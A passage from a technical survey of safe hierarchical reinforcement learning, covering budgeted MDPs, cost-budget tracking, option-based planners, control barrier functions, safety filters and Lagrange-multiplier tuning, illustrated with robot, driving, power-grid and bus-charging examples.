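Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, repair this by making the budget part of the state. Their policy takes the current budget as an input and chooses the next budget together with the action. In the two-leg journey, the useful choices at the start are "slow, with 0.1 left for leg two" and "fast, with 0.1 left for leg two". Their total costs are 0.1 and 0.5, so with a budget of 0.3 the robot picks the fast one with probability

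$$\frac{0.3 - 0.1}{0.5 - 0.1} = 0.5.$$

Either way, the robot reaches leg two with a budget of 0.1. If it solves the problem again there, it decides to go fast, as planned.

To find this mix, the planner plots the gain of each choice against its cost and draws the upper edge of the smallest convex shape around the points. Here the edge runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 3) to (0.5, 7). Carrara and colleagues prove that the planner can always use a point on this edge or a mix of two neighbouring points. The edge's slopes, 30 and 10, are the marginal gains of the two legs, so the edge gives the high level the information it needs to divide a budget.

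A policy of this kind covers a range of budgets, so an operator can change the limit without retraining it. Carrara and colleagues credit this idea to Boutilier and Lu, who introduced the budgeted Markov decision process in 2016 for problems with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. The extension to continuous states has no proof of convergence, because the budgeted update can push two different value estimates further apart. An ordinary Bellman update with discounting always brings them closer together, which is why repeating it converges. The budgeted calculation did converge in tests on a dialogue system and simulated driving.

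### Tracking the budget when outcomes are random

The policy of Carrara and colleagues sets the next budget before the outcome of the action is known. This is enough for the two-leg journey, where the second leg always starts the same way. If some outcomes are more dangerous than others, the budget should depend on which one occurs.

The obvious rule is to subtract each cost $c$ as it occurs and divide the remainder by the discount factor, so that the new budget is $b' = (b - c)/\gamma$. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows that this is safe when the environment and the policy are both deterministic, but may not be otherwise. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.3 and opens a door, with no discounting. Half the time the corridor behind it is empty, and the robot can finish at no cost. The other half it is crowded, and finishing costs at least 0.4. The rule leaves a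 budget of 0.3 in both cases. The robot has to exceed it by 0.1 in the crowded corridor, but may still use the whole 0.3 in the empty one. The average cost can therefore reach 0.35, which is above the original budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar correct the rule with the least possible future cost. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the least expected cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the cost of $a$ itself, and let $V_{\min}(s')$ be the least expected cost from the next state. The new budget is

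$$b' = V_{\min}(s') + \frac{b - Q_{\min}(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

At the door, $Q_{\min}$ is 0.2, so the robot has 0.1 to spare. Its budget becomes 0.5 in the crowded corridor and 0.1 in the empty one, for an average of 0.3.

The robot may take only actions whose $Q_{\min}$ is at most its current budget $b$. The second term is then never negative, so the new budget always covers the least cost from the next state. Because $Q_{\min}(s,a) = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\min}(s')]$, the average new budget is $(b-c)/\gamma$. The correction therefore moves budget between outcomes without adding any on average, and the episode's expected cost stays within the limit.

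This rule is cautious. On the two-leg journey, it never lets the robot go fast on leg one, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, even though going fast half the time would meet the safety limit. The gain is therefore 3 instead of 5. Brahmanage and Kumar found only a small loss of reward in a small grid world where they could calculate the best policy.

In further tests on 38 benchmark tasks, using only recorded data, the method's average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. Only one of four rival methods also stayed under the limit on average in every group, and it earned slightly less reward in two groups and much less in the third. None of these policies used options, but the update should also work with options, since a designer can calculate the least future cost for an option just as for a single action.

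### COBeTS: budgets inside a search over options

Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, combine a price with a running budget. Their planner, Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), is for robots that are unsure of their own state. Such a robot keeps a belief, a probability for each state it might be in, and plans from that. The designer supplies the options, and the planner chooses among them as follows:

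1. It simulates an option until the option stops, adds up the reward and cost, and continues with further options up to a set horizon. It favours options with a high reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. After each simulation, it raises $\lambda$ if the best-looking option's estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, and lowers it otherwise.
3. When the simulations are finished, it picks the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget.
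4. The robot runs the option. After each step, it subtracts the expected cost of that step from the budget and divides by $\gamma$. When the option stops, the search starts again with the new budget.

The penalty on cost guides the search towards safe plans, but only a long search can be expected to find one. Jamgochian and colleagues therefore offer a stronger guarantee, which they call anytime constraint satisfaction. If every option can keep to its assigned budget and does so, the robot satisfies the cost limit however early the search stops.

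Jamgochian and colleagues informally describe keeping to a budget as limiting cost while the option is in control, but their formal definition covers all expected future cost, including cost after the option has stopped. Under the informal definition, options that keep to their budgets only on average can together exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the first option costs 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average cost is 0.3, so it keeps to its budget. If it costs 0.6, the planner sets the next option's budget to zero and that option incurs no cost, but if it costs 0, the next option may incur the full 0.3. The total cost can then average 0.45.

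The formal version gives the guarantee but comes close to assuming it, because when applied to the first option, it already requires the expected cost of the whole episode to be within the limit. A designer can't check this by testing one option at a time. A stricter condition is easier to check. It requires that every option keep its cost within its assigned budget on every run, and that an option with no cost always be available. The remaining budget then can't fall below zero.

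The planner did well in tests against two flat planners that search over single actions. The last column gives the better of the two that stayed within the limit:

| Task | Cost limit | COBeTS: reward, cost | Best flat planner: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating itself on a line, then reaching a goal | 0.1 | 68.6, 0.027 | 5.9, 0 |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 0.000001 | 3.40, 0 | 1.50, 0 |
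| Vacuum robot with a bumper | 0.1 | 5.73, 0.038 | −3.76, 0 |
| Vacuum robot with a laser range sensor | 0.1 | 5.23, 0.020 | −4.55, 0 |

In the first task, the robot starts near position 2 but is unsure where it is. It can measure its position accurately near 10, but each step it spends above 12 has a cost of 1. A single jump of 10 would take it past 12 about half the time, for an expected cost of about 0.5, five times the limit. In the vacuum tasks, the flat planners could not search far enough ahead to find the goal and wandered around to avoid the forbidden area.

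A search over options needs far fewer branches than a flat search. With 7 actions and 3 possible observations at each step, a flat search 12 steps deep has $21^{12}$ branches, or about 7 quadrillion. If each option lasts four steps and the branching is otherwise the same, the tree has only $21^3 = 9{,}261$ branches. On the first task, the planner still found good plans when the experimenters added many more options than the robot's seven actions, including some made of three random actions.

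To test the guarantee, Jamgochian and colleagues restricted the robot on that task to three options that were all safe from the start. The planner met the limit even with very few simulations, while the flat planner used for comparison needed many. Most of the options contained much human knowledge, such as where to go for a clear reading, so these results reflect the hand-written controllers as well as the hierarchy.

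If the options can't stay within a budget, a monitor can stop an option when a violation is close and trigger replanning. Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may by then be in a state from which no safe plan exists.

### Standing limits inside options

With a standing limit, an option has the same cost limit on every run, regardless of how much cost the robot has already accumulated. A designer can therefore train and test each option separately and reuse it in other tasks. If an episode contains at most $K$ options and each has an undiscounted expected cost of at most $b$, the total expected cost is at most $Kb$.

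$K$ must be at least the number of options in the longest possible episode. If the robot might need ten options, a limit of 0.3 allows only 0.03 for each. On the two-leg journey, it could then go fast 7.5% of the time on leg one and 30% on leg two, for a total gain of 1.2. The robot cannot pass an unused allowance on to a later option.

A safety limit of zero is simple to divide, because if every option has zero cost, so does the episode, however many options it contains. Standing limits are therefore best for rules that must never be broken.

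In *HMARL-CBF*, by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, a high-level policy chooses a skill, such as cruising at a constant speed, for each self-driving car in a group. Each skill is an option with safety rules that apply at every step until the car reaches the skill's target or runs out of time.

Control barrier functions enforce the rules. Each one measures a safety margin, such as the distance to the next car minus the minimum allowed distance. The car may reduce the margin, but the maximum permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does. If that rate is half the margin per second, a car with 2 m to spare may close in at 1 m/s, and one with 0.2 m to spare at 0.1 m/s. At every step, the low level solves a small optimisation problem to find the best action that satisfies all the barriers. Training adjusts the parameters of this problem, so the low level can learn to drive well without removing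 the barriers.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that a car stays safe if it satisfies the barrier conditions and is safe when a rule first applies. The proof assumes that steering and acceleration affect the car's motion linearly at any given moment, although the paper describes an extension to other cases. There must also be an action that satisfies all the barriers at once, which is harder than satisfying each one separately, for instance when one car is braking ahead and another is close behind. Errors in the model of the car can also invalidate the guarantee, unless the designer uses barriers with an extra margin.

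In simulations of five road layouts, the four versions of the method had success rates between 93% and 99%. Two rival methods that limit expected cost never exceeded 34%. Ahmad and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered:

- With skills that had no barriers, the success rate was 14% at the intersection and zero everywhere else.
- With barriers but randomly chosen skills, it was between 65% and 94%.
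- Flat policies with a penalty for breaking the rules never succeeded.

The barriers clearly account for most of the success, and choosing skills well adds to it. Ahmad and colleagues did not test a flat policy with barriers, so the comparison does not show how much of the safety depends on having two levels.

### Filters and recovery options

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that fail the check. It can protect any option, including one that is still learning, but it needs a good replacement action. De Cooman and Suykens use an emergency braking option for this, which a car can start in any state. The same safety bounds also limit the actions the other options can take at each step.

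The bounds come from a comparison of stopping distances. With following speed $v_F$, leading speed $v_L$ and maximum braking rate $b_{\max}$, the gap $\Delta x$ between two cars has to satisfy

$$\min\left(\Delta x,\;\; \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b_{\max}} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b_{\max}}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}.$$

Suppose the robot's car is doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The robot's car needs 90 m to stop and the car in front needs 40 m, so the gap must exceed the safe distance by at least 50 m. The formula assumes both cars can brake equally hard. If the car in front can actually brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, and the gap must be 15 m longer.

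No car controlled by a learned policy crashed in the simulations, during training or testing. That includes cars controlled by a flat policy with the same bounds, so options were not necessary for safety here. The other cars all followed fixed rules that imitate simple human driving, which is an easier test than real traffic.

A filter can also use a simulator to look ahead. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a learned policy proposes changes to a power grid, such as disconnecting a line, and the filter simulates the next step before applying them. If any line would exceed its thermal limit, the filter looks for a safe action that changes as few of the proposed controls as possible. The filter itself is the low level, so there are no option policies that earn reward over several steps.

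In normal operation, with episodes of at most 200 steps, the filter helped a learned policy:

| Controller | Mean steps survived | Mean peak line load |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no filter | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned policy with filter | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 96% |

In the last row, random actions with the filter kept the grid running for less time than a learned policy without it. This suggests that safety still depends on the quality of the policy, although Malik describes the filter as enforcing safety regardless of it. The filter probably falls short because an action can be safe for one step and still lead to a state where every action is unsafe, and because the simulation does not account for disturbances such as a sudden rise in demand. When a line failed in the stress tests, the flat policy lasted fewer than 50 steps on average, while a two-level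 policy with the filter lasted the whole episode and rarely needed correction.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, makes the filter's threshold depend on how much of the cost limit remains, which ordinary filters do not. With a remaining budget $b_t$ and $T - t$ steps to go, the filter allows an action only if its cost is at most about $b_t/(T-t)$, and less in dense or changing traffic. If the cost estimate is accurate and a replacement action that meets the threshold is always available, each step uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total cost stays within the limit on every run. In four simulated driving tasks, adding the filter to a flat policy cut its average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

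Equal shares work badly if costs come in large units. With a limit of 25 near misses in 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025, so the filter blocks every near miss for the first 975 steps. If the robot has had none by then, the filter allows one on each of the last 25. On the two-leg journey, with each leg as one step, the threshold is 0.15 on leg one and 0.3 on leg two. The robot goes fast only on leg two and gains 3.

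A filter also changes what an option does. If the filter keeps stopping the robot at the edge of a crowd, a crossing that normally takes 20 steps might take 200 or never finish. An option model built from unfiltered runs would give the high-level policy the wrong duration, reward and end state, so the designer should build the model from runs with the filter on. The option also needs a time limit, like the one in the skills of Ahmad and colleagues, so that the high-level policy can eventually choose another route.

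## Training the option chooser and the option policies together

If neither the options nor the rule for choosing them exists in advance, an algorithm has to learn both from the same experience. Qi and colleagues do this at the bus depot with DAC-MAPPO-Lagrangian, which combines the double actor-critic construction of Zhang and Whiteson, multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), and Lagrange multipliers for the safety limit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common training method that improves a policy in small steps, and the multi-agent version treats each bus as a separate decision-maker.

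### One round of training

The algorithm trains five neural networks. One represents $\mu$, one represents $\beta$, and a third, which all the buses share, sets the charging power. The other two are the reward critic and the cost critic. A round of training covers ten simulated days:

1. At the start of a day, $\mu$ picks a charger allocation, which is the option. At each later ten-minute step, the algorithm samples an allocation from $\pi_H$, which may keep the present one.
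2. Each bus on a charger samples a charging power. The shared network sees that bus's own battery and timetable, recent prices and solar output, and the allocation, but not the other buses' batteries.
3. The simulator returns the reward (minus the operating cost), the safety cost and the next state, and the algorithm stores them.
4. At the end of the day, the algorithm estimates a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every choice at each level. It combines them into a cost-adjusted advantage, $A^{\text{adj}} = A^R - \lambda A^C$.
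5. After ten days, it updates the high-level policy and then the charging policy, so that choices with a positive adjusted advantage become more likely.
6. It updates both multipliers by the rule given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a cost limit $d$ of 0.025.
7. It fits the two critics to the reward and cost totals that followed each step, ready for the next round.

PPO limits how far a single update goes. If $\rho$ is the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability, each level maximises the average of

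$$\min\big(\rho\,A^{\text{adj}},\;\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A^{\text{adj}}\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end. Once a good choice has become 20% more likely, the objective gives no further reason to raise its probability in that round.

The multiplier rises much faster than it falls because the limit is close to zero. If one bus is 5 kWh short for an hour on one of the ten days, the average cost is 3, and $\lambda$ rises by about 0.03. A round with no shortfall lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.00025, so it takes 119 such rounds to reverse that increase.

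### Results at the two depots

Qi and colleagues trained on electricity prices and solar output from 2022. They did three training runs per depot and tested each on 500 one-day episodes from 2023. The return is minus the operating cost, so values closer to zero are better. The violation rate is the share of days on which any bus fell below a 20% charge.

| Method | 6 buses, 3 chargers: return, violation rate | 20 buses, 10 chargers: return, violation rate | Training episodes until stable |
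|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with perfect information | −12.55, 0% | −45.76, 0% | none needed |
| Two-level learner with multipliers | −12.63, 0.8% | −46.11, 1.1% | 8,000; 14,500 |
| Two-level learner with a fixed penalty | −12.85, 8.9% | −49.65, 13.0% | 17,500; 26,000 |
| Solver with forecasts | −13.92, 16.8% | −51.13, 17.4% | none needed |

The learner with multipliers came within 1% of a solver that knew every price and travel time in advance. The solver with forecasts is a weaker baseline than it could be because it follows a plan computed beforehand, while a real depot could solve the problem again whenever a bus came back late.

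Both learned methods in the table use the same two-level structure, so comparing them measures the combined effect of the multipliers and the separate cost critic they require. It does not measure the effect of the split. Qi and colleagues did not include a flat learner with a multiplier, which would have been the natural test of the split.

The fixed penalty was 2.5 per unit of safety cost at both depots. A badly chosen penalty probably does not explain the whole gap. If a policy is optimal for its penalty, no other policy can have both a higher return and a lower expected cost. The learner with multipliers had a higher return and fewer violations. Assuming that fewer violations also meant a lower expected cost, the fixed-penalty learner had probably not found the best policy even for its own penalty. On the one day that the paper shows in detail, the fixed-penalty policy kept the batteries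 fuller until evening and sold no electricity in the morning, so it was less profitable without being safer overall.

The safety results also vary between runs. At the small depot, all 12 days with violations came from the second run, which had a violation rate of 2.4%. At the large depot, the rates for the three runs were 0.2%, 3.2% and 0%. Each run was tested on a different four-month season, and the second season was the hardest for every method that had any violations. The differences therefore reflect both chance in training and the difficulty of the season, and the three runs do not show how much each contributed.

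The results also don't show whether the trained policies met their own limit, because Qi and colleagues report how often shortfalls occurred but not their average size. The second small-depot policy had shortfalls on 12 of 500 days, so it met the limit of 0.025 only if the average cost on those days was at most about 1, which is the cost of one bus being 1 kWh short for a single ten-minute step.

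Qi and colleagues also tuned the limit, trying several values and choosing the one that best balanced operating cost against violations. The multiplier removed the need to search for a penalty, but they searched for a limit instead.

### What the duality bound covers

Qi and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the high-level problem. Let $P_H^*$ be the best return within the cost limit, and $D_H^*$ the best value of the priced problem when neural networks represent the policy. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, then

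$$P_H^* \;\ge\; D_H^* \;\ge\; P_H^* - (B_r + \lambda^* B_c)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the reward and cost of one step, $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier for a slightly altered limit, and $\epsilon$ measures how closely the networks can imitate any policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss is $B_r + \lambda^* B_c$, about as much as one very bad step.

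The bus problem has no discounting, however, so $\gamma = 1$, the fraction is infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee. A bound for the bus problem would have to depend on the 144 steps in a day, and the paper does not derive one.

The theorem also assumes a fixed charging policy. $P_H^*$ is the best return any allocation rule can achieve with the current charging policy. If that policy is poor, $P_H^*$ may be far below what the depot could achieve with a better one. The paper states that the same result holds for the low level but does not prove it.

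If nothing restricts the policies, one result can cover both levels. Choosing an allocation and all the charging powers together at every step is an ordinary CMDP, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which rules out a duality gap for single-step actions, applies directly to a discounted version of the whole problem, with one multiplier.

The charging policy does not meet that condition, because it samples each bus's charging power independently. Suppose one good plan charges bus A quickly and bus B slowly, and another does the reverse. The duality argument needs a policy that follows each plan half the time. If each bus independently charges quickly half the time, both will charge quickly a quarter of the time, which neither plan allows. The buses could coordinate if they shared a random number, but the published algorithm does not provide one.

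Even with no duality gap, the theorem compares only the best achievable values. Whether training reaches them depends on how the two levels learn from each other.

### An option that is never chosen

Suppose the delivery robot can go through a corridor or across a courtyard. Its corridor option works well, but its courtyard option is untrained. The cost limit is 0.1.

| Option | Reward | Expected cost |
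|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 0 |
| Courtyard, untrained | 1 | 4 |
| Courtyard, fully trained | 8 | 0.05 |

The best solution is to train the courtyard option and always use it, for a reward of 8. But if the high-level policy is optimized while that option is untrained, it will always choose the corridor. The low level then gets no data from the courtyard, so the courtyard option does not improve and the high-level policy keeps choosing the corridor. The reward stays at 5 because neither level can increase it by changing alone.

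Alternating updates never lower the reward if each level in turn finds its best policy within the limit while the other stays fixed. But the reward can stop improving at a point like this one. Small updates to both levels at once don't escape it either, because the training signal for the courtyard option is proportional to how often the robot uses it.

Normally, the robot could learn how to improve the option from a few crossings, but the cost limit restricts this exploration. At a cost of 4 per crossing, the robot can use the untrained courtyard option in at most 2.5% of episodes. A tighter limit leaves even less data for training the options that most need improvement.

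In a simulator, the designer can train each option separately before training the option chooser $\mu$, or force every option to run in a fixed share of episodes. The designer should exclude the forced episodes from the multiplier update, because they would raise $\lambda$ in response to risks that the finished controller will not take. On a real robot, the forced episodes cause real harm, so separate training in simulation is safer.

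Sharing a network between options also helps. At the depot, one network sets the charging power under every allocation, so training under common allocations also changes how the buses charge under rare ones. This is essential at the larger depot, where 14,500 days contain only about 2.1 million steps to cover 616,666 possible allocations. But the change is not always an improvement, because a rare allocation may call for different charging.

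Zhang and Whiteson observe something similar without a cost limit. Their method updates only the option that is running, and they note that within a single task one "mighty" option may dominate the others. When they trained a simulated cheetah with four options to run forwards, one of the options hardly ran. After they switched the task to running backwards, that option became the one for pushing with the right leg. A little-used option can therefore become useful, but in this case it did so only after the task changed.

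### When both levels change at once

Qi and colleagues update both levels from the same ten days of data. This is sound for very small steps, because changing each policy in the direction that improves the shared penalized objective is ordinary gradient ascent on the whole controller. For larger steps, each level's update assumes that the other level stays fixed.

Suppose the robot crosses the lobby in half of its episodes, at an expected cost of 0.8 per crossing, so its average cost per episode is 0.4, and the limit is 0.2. The high level could meet the limit by halving the number of crossings, or the low level could meet it by halving the cost of each one. If both do so, the average cost falls to 0.1, and the robot gives up more reward than the limit requires. The multiplier then falls, and if both levels reverse their changes, the average cost returns to 0.4, twice the limit.

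PPO's clipping only partly prevents this because it applies to each decision-maker separately. With ten buses charging, an allocation and its ten charging powers involve 11 probability ratios. If each ratio reaches 1.2, the combination becomes $1.2^{11} \approx 7.4$ times as likely after one round. At the smaller depot, which has four ratios, it becomes about 2.1 times as likely.

A designer can reduce the effect by taking smaller policy steps, or by updating the levels in turn and collecting new data in between. Updating in turn roughly doubles the data needed if each level still needs a full batch. A check that needs less data is to measure the cost again after each joint update and halve the step size if the cost has changed much more than predicted for either level's update alone. Zhang and Whiteson also prefer methods that discard old data while options are still changing, since those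 data come from options that no longer exist.

### Options that shrink or never end

Training can also change how long options last. In Zhang and Whiteson's experiments, the active option became likely to stop as training went on, but the high-level policy kept reselecting it.

The usual rule for training $\beta$ explains why this happens. It raises $\beta$, the stopping probability, where the running option's value is below the average value of the options $\mu$ would choose, and lowers it where the running option's value is above that average. If $\mu$ always picks the best option, the running option can at most tie with it. The rule then never lowers $\beta$, and any small disadvantage, even one caused by an error in the critic, raises it.

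A switching penalty $\eta$, like the deliberation cost from earlier, corrects this. An option then becomes more likely to stop only if another option's value is higher by more than $\eta$. If the running option is worth 5.00, the best alternative is worth 5.01 and $\eta$ is 0.02, the controller learns to continue. At the depot, the penalty is 0.1 for each bus unplugged.

A high termination probability $\beta$ does not necessarily mean that options have collapsed, because the option chooser $\mu$ can pick the same option again. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu$ picks the current option half the time, the option continues with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. The probability is also 0.95 if $\beta = 1$ and $\mu$ picks the current option 95% of the time. At the depot, $\mu$ sees the previous allocation, so it could reproduce any high-level policy with $\beta$ fixed at 1. A better measure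 of collapse is how long the same option stays active, which Qi and colleagues do not report.

The two kinds of collapse affect safety differently. If every option lasts one step, the controller works like a flat policy. It loses any benefit of committing to a longer action, but the high level can respond to danger at once. If one option never ends, the high level cannot respond, and raising its multiplier has no effect while the option runs. The depot's forced stops prevent this second case.

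A cost limit can also make the high level collapse onto a single option. Suppose early accidents push $\lambda$ very high, and one of the robot's options is to wait at no cost. The high level learns to wait in every episode, so the other options get no training and remain dangerous. By the time $\lambda$ falls again, the probability of choosing them may be too low for learning to restart. Recording each option's share of the training steps, as well as its length, helps detect this problem.

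### Safe Option-Critic: penalising surprise

An earlier approach to learning safe options has no cost signal and no limit. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, penalise options whose results are hard to predict. The prediction error $\delta$ of one step is the reward received plus the discounted value on arrival, minus the value the critic expected. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\,\delta^2\,\big],$$

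where $Q$ is the expected total reward from the first state and option, and the designer sets the weight $\psi$. The penalty applies only to the first state and option of an episode.

This objective treats risk differently from a CMDP. If every lobby crossing causes exactly one near miss, and each near miss deducts 1 from the reward, the critic learns to predict the deduction and the objective's penalty disappears. If a delivery earns a random bonus of either 0 or 20, the penalty discourages the delivery even though nobody is at risk.

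Jain and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms. Ordinary cells gave a reward of 0, and slippery cells gave a random reward between −15 and 15 that also averaged 0, so a learner that considered only the average had no reason to avoid the slippery cells. With $\psi = 0.05$, the robot avoided them and its returns varied less.

They also trained four options on three Atari games. These are average scores over 100 games after training:

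| Weight $\psi$ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

The best weight improved the score in every game, although the gain in Q*bert was only about one standard error. A slightly larger weight ruined performance in Q*bert. The scores measure reward, not harm, so they show that a little caution can increase reward, but not that the options were safe.

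Jain and colleagues conclude that the penalty should not affect when an option stops, because each option's own policy is responsible for its safety. Their derivation averages the error over the possible next states before squaring it, and with exact values that average is always zero. The algorithm instead squares the error from a single observed step, and that error does depend on when the option stops.

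Suppose the lobby is equally likely to be empty or crowded, and the running option is worth 10 when the lobby is empty and 2 when it is crowded. With no other source of error, the mean squared error is 16. If the option instead stops when the lobby is crowded, and another option worth 6 there takes over, the values are 10 and 6 and the mean squared error is 4. Stopping reduces the risk by three quarters, but the training rule for $\beta$ does not account for this reduction.

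### Setting the multiplier

The Lagrange multiplier is usually the hardest part of such a system to tune. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

The most useful measurements come from learners that don't use options. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They first tried 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ on each task. The best value differed from task to task, and reward dropped when $\lambda$ was higher than necessary.

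They then adjusted $\lambda$ automatically, starting from 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. This matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned more reward on the two harder ones. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gain to $\lambda$ starting near zero, which lets the robot learn the task before correcting its behaviour to meet the limit, whereas a fixed penalty makes it cautious from the start. The same thing may have happened at the depot, where the learner with a fixed penalty ended up costlier and less safe. A low starting value makes sense only in simulation, because the early policies are dangerous.

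The plain update tends to oscillate. It adds up past violations, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit, and by then it is too high. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update, a standard tool of control engineering, adds two quicker responses:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\;\; K_P\,e + K_I \textstyle\sum e + K_D\,\Delta\big).$$

Here $e$ is the present excess over the limit, $\sum e$ is the accumulated excess, and $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with a version that used only the first two terms:

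| Task | Best return within the limit: plain, PI | Share of time over the limit after first meeting it: plain, PI |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99, 47.82 | 44.7%, 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76, never met the limit | 47.3%, not applicable |
| Button | 5.23, 4.17 | 24.4%, 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04, 3.63 | 20.8%, 2.2% |

The PI update made $\lambda$ smoother on every task but was clearly safer on only two. This may be partly because both gains were set to 0.0001. With the formulas as written, an excess of 10 adds 0.001 to the accumulated term, compared with 0.35 under the plain update. On the Goal task, $\lambda$ might have risen too slowly to ever become high enough. Spoor and colleagues tried only this pair of gains.

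Other tests confirm that the gains matter. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), cutting $K_D$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to almost 100% on a task where a simulated car pushes a box. On a second task, the rate was above 99% at every value of $K_D$ tried. *LOCU* (2026) reports that when several costs were limited at once, only a narrow range of gains kept them steadily near their limits.

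Several remedies change the objective as well as the update:

- *Rescaling.* Dividing the priced objective by $1 + \lambda$ keeps policy updates from growing with the multiplier, as *CSPO* (2026) explains in its account of the PID method. At $\lambda = 9$, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9.
- *A quadratic penalty.* Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, add a term that grows with the square of the violation. With a penalty factor of 0.5, an excess of 3 raises the effective price from 2 to 3.5 at once. The plain update with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise it to 2.03.
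- *A smoother response.* If an algorithm solved for the worst-case multiplier exactly in each round, $\lambda$ would jump between zero and its maximum, because the priced objective is linear in $\lambda$. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these jumps and find the multiplier with a short numerical search. Their method met the average cost limit in all six of their test settings.

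Zhang and colleagues use a different multiplier for each state because their safety requirement applies to every state separately. For a single limit on total cost, as in the two-leg journey, one shared multiplier is still the right choice.

None of these tuning studies used options. A two-level controller probably needs a smaller learning rate for $\lambda$ than a flat one, because both levels react to every change in $\lambda$. The published values don't transfer directly anyway, because $\lambda$ is measured in reward per unit of cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the starting value and learning rate of $\lambda$ must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

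A designer can reasonably start with one shared multiplier, initialized near zero when training in simulation, and a learning rate at which a typical violation changes $\lambda$ by a few per cent of its expected final value. If the cost swings above and below the limit, the designer can lower the learning rate or add a small proportional term. Spoor and colleagues also suggest saving the policy throughout training and deploying the best version rather than the last. With options, the designer must save both levels from the same round, because a high-level policy from one round may rely on option policies that later training changed.

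## Methods that set subgoals for a low-level controller

The options at the bus depot come from a fixed list of charger allocations. For a robot that has to cross a building, the high-level policy can instead choose a place to reach, called a subgoal, and the low-level policy moves the robot there. This makes long journeys easier to learn, but the low-level policy then pursues the subgoal rather than the task reward, and the safety limit is harder to pass down to it.

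### What a subgoal changes

The high-level policy picks a subgoal $g$ every $k$ steps, and the low-level policy $\pi_L(a \mid s, g)$ picks the action at each step. The delivery robot might aim for a point four metres ahead, near the lift, and pick a new point 20 steps later. Each subgoal still defines an option, which can start in any state and stops after $k$ steps. There are infinitely many possible subgoals, so a single network, called a goal-conditioned policy, takes the subgoal as an input.

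The charging policy at the depot learns from the task's own reward, but a goal-conditioned policy usually learns from the robot's distance to the subgoal. Gorbov and colleagues use the reward $-\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert$, where $\phi$ extracts the robot's position from its state. This gives feedback at every step, even if the task gives a reward only on delivery, and the robot can practise on random subgoals before it has any deliveries to make. However, this reward has no penalty for going through a crowd, so the low level does so when that is the quickest way to the lift. Zhang and Whiteson's guarantee that improving either level improves the whole controller also no longer applies.

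The cost accounting is less affected, because the value identities for cost depend on how the two policies behave, whatever reward trained them. The high-level cost of a subgoal is still the cost of all $k$ steps plus the expected cost from the robot's position after those steps. *S3* (2026) calls this position the landing state, and it can differ from the subgoal. Suppose a plan has two legs, each with an expected cost of 0.1 from its planned starting point. In 30% of runs, the robot lands short of the first subgoal, and the second leg then has a cost of 0.5. The planned cost is 0.2, but the true expected cost is $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. A planner with a limit of 0.25 would accept this route even though its true expected cost exceeds the limit.

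Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* that each goal is in effect a separate task for a goal-conditioned policy. A cost limit belongs to one task, so it does not transfer easily from one goal to another. A limit of 0.3 might suit a trip across the building but be far too loose for a trip to the next desk. They therefore treat the low-level policy's limit as a tuning setting that discourages unsafe actions without forbidding them.

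### Why a safe route can lead to an unsafe journey

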